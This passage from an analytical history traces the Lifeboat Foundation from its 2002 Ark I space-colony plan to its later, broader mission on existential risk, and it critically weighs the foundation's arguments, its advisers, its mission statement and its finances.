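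Many of the passengers would be chosen by lottery, with tickets at "a dollar or so" and the journey included in the prize. The interviewer worried about dividing families, and according to Space N Stuff, each winner could bring three companions, so 250 winners could fill the ark. Other places would be sold or awarded through scholarships. Poor health would exclude only people who were highly contagious or too frail for the trip. The lottery was a clever way to attract demand, since many people will risk a dollar on something they would never save up for, but it would not have raised nearly enough money. If Ark I had cost only as much as the International Space Station, roughly $100 billion, the foundation would have had to sell about 16 tickets to every person alive, before paying for the lottery itself.

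The plan kept the politics of Oceania. Each colony would make its own laws, and residents would pay for goods and services as they had on Earth, because "consumerism will not die alongside our planet". The dead could be placed in cryonic suspension or sent into the sun. Klien no longer needed to persuade a government to sell him sovereignty, but residents would find it much harder to leave a colony whose laws they disliked.

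The timetable began with public education, support for space technology and money for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, all by 2004. Work on self-sustaining technologies would be "in full swing" by 2010 and complete by 2018, when a for-profit company would start building the first colony. The goal for 2020 was to promote free enterprise in space, and in the second interview that was also the date for the first working colonies. The ark was therefore expected in about the same year as the weapons it was meant to escape. Klien admitted that it would be "a close call", and cited a forecast from British Telecommunications that terrorists might use dangerous bioweapons within three years. The foundation now gives 2040 as the completion date for the technologies, and hopes that corporations will build the colonies.

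### Dickey and the silence of the stars

The man who started the Extropians' debate was almost certainly the Michael Dickey who designed the ark. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Dickey* credits him with most of Ark I's design and all of its 3D graphics, and describes him as an active Extropian who worked full-time for a global pharmaceutical company, which fits the Pfizer address. In February 2002 he wrote only that he was curious, so he may have joined the project later, or he may have already belonged to it and been testing opinion.

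In an essay on the same page, Dickey gave an argument for the ark that the first text lacks. The galaxy has about 400 billion stars, he wrote, so even if each condition for intelligent life is met only once in 10,000 cases, thousands of civilisations should exist, yet nobody has seen any. One explanation is that technology makes it steadily easier for a few people to kill many, until every civilisation destroys itself. Dickey thought it more likely that humans were among the first civilisations, but he wanted the ark as insurance in case he was wrong, just as he wore a seat belt.

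His arithmetic is wrong. Two conditions, each with odds of one in 10,000, leave 4,000 civilisations, but a third condition leaves fewer than one, and he listed more than three. Given his own numbers, the empty sky needs no other explanation. Even if civilisations usually destroy themselves, that casts doubt on arks, because some of those civilisations would presumably have thought of building one. His point about insurance still stands, since it requires only a modest chance of disaster and an affordable ark that works.

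### Reception and progress to early 2003

People outside the Extropians' circle were less patient. A discussion on the community weblog MetaFilter, *Space Colony* (2002), began on 6 July with a member who thought the colony was a stupid idea and didn't want to live next to a nuclear reactor with no way out. Others answered that the crew could throw the reactor overboard. One compared the plan to the James Bond film *Moonraker*, whose villain puts perfect people into orbit and tries to kill everyone else. Another suspected a scam but loved the idea. The best criticism came from a member who argued that terrorists could make the Earth uncomfortable but could hardly destroy its whole ecosystem. This member preferred the Mars Society, which had already built and tested a prototype base in northern Canada.

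By February 2003 Klien could point to coverage in seven languages, though some of it was careless. *Group makes plans to explore life-like Earth on other planets*, an item in the student newspaper The Oracle, used answers that match his August interview almost word for word, but reported that he would take "safe" people to other planets within a few years. Klien told Space N Stuff that more than 50 companies offered discounts to members, and that IBM, Microsoft and Sun would match their employees' donations. Large American companies match gifts to many charities, so the matching is weak evidence that these companies supported a space ark.

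The engineering moved slowly. In August 2002 Klien was working on "phase 4, the technical credibility" of Ark I and was about to fly to England to meet a multibillionaire. Six months later he said phase 4 was nearly complete and didn't mention the billionaire. The foundation was considering a grant for a competition to build small electromagnetic launchers for gliders. It was also asking the public to lend spare computer time to a search for smallpox drugs, which would protect people who stayed on Earth.

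## From space ark to a general mission on existential risk, 2003 to 2007 and after

Klien sold his web hosting company, Colossus, in October 2005 to work for the Lifeboat Foundation full-time, according to the foundation's biography of him. The ark was still its main project. NHNE's *Ray Kurzweil Joins Lifeboat Foundation* (2005), sent to an email news list that month, includes the foundation's description of its aim at the time, which was to protect humanity from "the growing threat of terrorism and technological cataclysm", with "an emphasis on self-contained space arks". By March 2006 the foundation had made space colonies a fallback, and by August 2007 it had a mission statement broad enough to cover almost any way humanity might end.

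### Recruiting advisers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had just joined the foundation's Scientific Advisory Board. He had built reading machines for the blind and music synthesisers, and his new book, *The Singularity Is Near*, made him the best-known advocate of the singularity. His name probably helped with recruiting. The science-fiction writer Sawyer (2006) announced that he had joined too in a post titled *Scientific Advisory Board*, which listed Kurzweil first among his new colleagues, ahead of two Nobel laureates. Two of the others he named were also science-fiction writers. The board had 200 members in 23 sub-boards by September 2006, and the Lifeboat Foundation (2008) announced its 500th member in January 2008.

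One of Klien's stated principles is "assembling the largest collection of the best people he can find". Joining seems to have required little, and a long list of eminent members is weak evidence that they did any work. But a few of them did change the foundation. Its early 2006 newsletter, *2006 Guardian Award Winners Develop Defenses Against Harmful Nanotechnology and Biotechnology*, credits the novelist David Brin with suggesting new content for the website and rewriting its timeline. Bill Joy, who had doubted in 2000 that people leaving Earth could escape the dangers, gave advice on graphic design and received a 2006 Guardian Award. The foundation replaced the pictures of Ark I at the top of its web pages with a picture of the Earth supplied by Michael Dickey, the ark's designer.

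Klien also emailed Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, in October 2005, and Aaronson published his refusal on his blog. In *Missing the boat*, Aaronson (2005) wrote that he distrusted predictions about specific technologies, especially the kind a science-fiction writer would make, and thought the risk of grey goo was small. He argued that nobody could know which precautions would help against such unlikely events. For example, people might outlaw grey goo as a precaution, then launch an ark that alerted hostile aliens whose warships only grey goo could destroy. He didn't think this was likely, but he had no idea whether it was less likely than Klien's scenarios. He also considered climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation more pressing.

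In the best reply, a reader pointed out that an ark would protect people from those dangers too. The reader added that if the aim is to maximise the number of people who ever live, the chance of settling other planets matters more than almost anything else, because humanity could then outlast the Sun by perhaps a trillion years. Aaronson answered that a working ark was itself improbable. He cited the failure of Biosphere 2, a sealed artificial ecosystem in Arizona, and the lack of interest in settling Antarctica permanently, which would be much easier than settling space.

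Aaronson has been right about the ark so far, but his argument about precautions would also count against a treaty on nuclear weapons, which could backfire in some way that nobody has imagined. That possibility is a reason to reject the treaty only if the harm is about as likely as the benefit. With trillions of years at stake, the reader's argument would justify almost any scheme with a tiny chance of success, so it is no use for choosing between a good ark and a bad one.

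Patri Friedman, who later co-founded the Seasteading Institute, declined a place for a different reason. In a 2007 comment on the economics blog Econlib, he wrote that the foundation had asked him because of his work on floating cities, and that he had refused because of a former associate's account of what happened to the Atlantis Project's money. The comment is good evidence of why Friedman refused, but he was repeating the account secondhand and offered no documents, so it is poor evidence about the money itself. Klien did not reply in the thread.

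### The mission statement

The mission statement in the Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ* commits the foundation to "encouraging scientific advancements while helping humanity survive existential risks" and the possible misuse of powerful technologies, including genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics and AI. The foundation expects these technologies to keep growing more powerful on the way to the Singularity. It promises to speed up defences such as new ways to fight viruses, and "even self-sustaining space colonies in case the other defensive strategies fail". It also accepts that people might sometimes relinquish a technology in the public interest.

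Almost none of this was in the text that Dickey copied to the Extropians in February 2002. The versions that NHNE, Sawyer and Wikipedia copied or paraphrased show roughly when each part was added.

| Date | Purpose | Place of space colonies |
|---|---|---|
| February 2002 | Saving humanity from extinction by terrorists or accidents | The main remedy |
| October 2005 | Protection from terrorism and "technological cataclysm" | The emphasis, among "all possible options" |
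| March 2006 | Safe use of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics on the way to the Singularity, with relinquishment "when feasible" | A fallback |
| October 2006 | Survival of existential risks and of the misuse of these technologies | A fallback |
| By August 2007 | The same, after a new opening about encouraging science | A fallback |

The opening about science came last. The foundation probably added it between October 2006 and August 2007, when Klien quoted it. The opening is missing from Sawyer's version, which he presented as the foundation's own description, and from a similar sentence in a September 2006 announcement of the 200th adviser. It is also missing from Wikipedia's October 2006 version, but that is weaker evidence because the site's editors may have been paraphrasing.

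The term "existential risks" gave the foundation a purpose that did not depend on the attacks of 11 September. Its Wikipedia entry now traced that purpose to the ethical premise that nothing people could do was more useful than making extinction less likely, and quoted Bostrom's maxim "Minimize existential risk!" The term also covered natural dangers such as asteroids. The foundation used it loosely. According to the same entry, it concentrated on threats to all life, but its FAQ also covers global warming and old Soviet warheads, neither of which would end all life. The odds in the FAQ are also more cautious than those in the 2002 text. The foundation cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who saw "a better than even chance of making it through".

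Joy had singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in 2000. The foundation now considered genetics already dangerous, expected dangerous nanotechnology by 2020 or sooner, and thought robotics might become dangerous as early as 2035. It had also changed its mind about grey goo. It decided that engineers could easily design machines that would not run wild by accident, so the greater danger was someone building grey goo on purpose, as hobbyists write computer viruses.

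The foundation had listed AI in 2002 without explanation. It later backed "Friendly AI", the Singularity Institute's proposal for building safe and benevolent machines. Yudkowsky, who worked there, had told the Extropians that an ark would do nothing about superhuman intelligence, and the foundation had in effect accepted his point. But AI was not yet a priority. The foundation wanted a $100 billion programme against viruses, and in October 2006 its own AI programme was still only planned.

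The foundation's version of relinquishment was much narrower than Joy's, because it thought slowing down dangerous technologies was usually impossible. In its mission statement, it gave the example that the American government should not have put the "recipe" for the 1918 flu virus on the internet. Joy and Kurzweil had argued this in the *New York Times* in 2005, so the example probably came from them.

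Putting the colonies last reversed the 2002 argument that no defence on Earth would be enough. The foundation's new NanoShield elaborated on Drexler's active shield. The foundation still admitted that hackers or a software bug could turn the shield against the people it protected, and that the shield's owners might use it to oppress everyone else. Colonies remained the foundation's only answer to antimatter bombs and particle accelerator accidents. Klien's older idea of a refuge at sea was no longer part of the plan. In its FAQ, the foundation rejects islands because nowhere on the Earth's surface would be safe, and deep-sea colonies because grey goo could reach them.

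In the FAQ, the foundation also answered Samantha Atkins's objection that the dangers would travel with the colonists. It claimed that the Earth would need security "six million times as strict" as a space colony's to have the same chance of survival. The figure apparently comes from dividing the world's six billion people by the thousand on an ark. This assumes that everyone has the same small chance of destroying the place where they live. But one person with an ordinary bomb might destroy a space station and could not destroy the Earth, so the colony's real advantage is much smaller.

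### Programmes and the Alliance to Rescue Civilization

The foundation began to organise its work into programmes. It launched BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats on 17 August 2006 and announced 11 more, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006). One of them was to "prevent antimatter-based annihilation". Philippe van Nedervelde, the foundation's chief evangelist, said it was filling a gap left by governments and corporations, which "only think short term". A programme seems to have been mainly a document to which advisers and the public could add suggestions, so starting one took little work, and a month later there were 21.

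In *Risks Not Worth Worrying About*, a Lifeboat Foundation blog post of 21 August 2007, a contributor wrote that there were dozens of existential risks and that the foundation, which had little money or time, needed to choose the areas where it could do the most good. The list of programmes continued to grow slowly, reaching 26 by the time the foundation announced its 1,500th adviser (Lifeboat Foundation, 2011).

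Space became somewhat more prominent in the foundation's work again when the Alliance to Rescue Civilization joined it. The space writer William Burrows had helped set up the Alliance to keep a record of civilisation where no catastrophe on Earth could destroy it. Its organisers included Robert Shapiro, a biochemist at New York University. The organisers wanted a station on the Moon with DNA samples of all life on Earth and a compendium of all human knowledge, according to Kurzweil Library's *Life After Earth* (2006), a summary of a *New York Times* article. The crew would have frozen eggs and sperm with which they could restart the human population.

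*Darwin and Luna* (2007), published on Centauri Dreams, noted that the Alliance was part of the foundation by 2 February 2007. That day Burrows argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that human survival was the "overriding reason" to settle the Moon. As a site, the Moon had several advantages over Ark I's low orbit. It has soil for radiation shielding, a base there needs no fuel to stay up, and it is about a thousand times further from the Earth. An archive could be useful long before a colony could support itself, but only if survivors had some way to read it.

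### "Religion of Science"

Klien explained the mission statement's opening in an essay, "Religion of Science", dated 13 August 2007. It appeared on Atlas Shrugs, the blog of Pamela Geller, an American conservative known for campaigning against Islam. Klien argued that faith in science had become a religion and would soon be capable of "mass human sacrifice". He based this on Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", the claim that technological progress keeps speeding up. Kurzweil drew mostly hopeful conclusions from the law, but Klien wrote that no civilisation on any planet had survived the religion so far, and cited the Doomsday argument in support.

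The physicist Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed the Doomsday argument in the 1980s. It is based on the assumption that you are a random sample from all the people who will ever live. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, so you are about the 100 billionth. Humanity might die out after 200 billion births, or it might spread and reach 200 trillion. The chance that a random person has your exact place in the birth order is one in 200 billion in the first case and one in 200 trillion, a thousand times smaller, in the second.

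Suppose you gave the early end a 1 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, before considering your place. The evidence multiplies those odds by a thousand, making them 1,000 to 99, or a chance of about 91 per cent.

The main objection is that the argument counts your place in the order as evidence but ignores the fact that you exist. If you might never have been born, you were a thousand times more likely to be born in the future with a thousand times as many people. This multiplies the odds by a thousand in the other direction, and the chance of an early end falls back to 1 per cent. A problem with the objection is that the same reasoning favours any theory with more people in it, however strange, before anyone has tested it. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

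Klien took the argument to show that the Earth has the most technologically advanced civilisation that people could possibly know about. He presumably reasoned that if civilisations often survived and spread, most observers would belong to a huge, old one, so finding oneself on a single young planet would be surprising. Even if that is right, it gives no reason to blame science for the end of other civilisations, since asteroids and natural plagues could also have destroyed them. The argument also counts against Klien's remedy, unless the colonies stayed small. If his colonists repopulated the Earth and settled other planets, humanity would have the kind of enormous future that the argument makes improbable.

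At the end of the essay, Klien called for self-sustaining colonies "in space and elsewhere" and explained how he meant to pay for them. He wrote that he had built the foundation around "a Trojan Horse meme", a meme being an idea that spreads from person to person. His example was the opening about encouraging science, which put his goals in the language of people who believed in science, to raise enough money for "at least SOME people" to survive. Some readers later wondered whether Klien wrote this passage, because another of his 2007 pieces on Geller's blog discussed the Religion of Science without mentioning a Trojan horse. But the foundation did add the opening late, which fits the essay's account.

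If the passage is Klien's, he chose the opening to win over people who might not have supported a group that saw science as a threat, and anyone who gave money because of it has a fair complaint. But the foundation had openly advertised the ark since 2002, and the mission statement still included colonies a few lines below the words about science. The statement did disguise his priorities, since it put the colonies last and the essay made them the goal. Klien did not oppose technology in general, because the colonies needed a great deal of it. The essay is also weak evidence of the aims of the advisers, who had joined because of the public description.

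### The foundation in 2026

The Lifeboat Foundation now has more than 3,000 advisers and lists programmes on subjects from AI to bunkers. Ark I is still at the design stage, and Doehring, in *Space Habitats*, calls such colonies a "backup plan". Outside reporters have found few results. Ashlee Vance reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in 2011 that the foundation had raised more than $500,000 and spent most of it on holding conferences and publishing papers. In *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go*, the cryptocurrency news site Protos reported no public evidence that the foundation had worked on the shields. In *Lifeboat Foundation’s donations are a blast from crypto past*, Protos counted over 1,100 bitcoins in donations, though the two articles disagree about whether the foundation still holds much of its cryptocurrency.

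Protos also reported that the foundation last filed paperwork with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, in 2016, and that it had been on the list of automatically revoked tax exemptions since 2020. But the IRS's *Automatic Revocation of Exemption* explains that organisations stay on that list after the IRS reinstates them, and Gudsy lists donations to the foundation as deductible as of August 2024. The foundation probably lost its exemption in 2020 and regained it in 2024.
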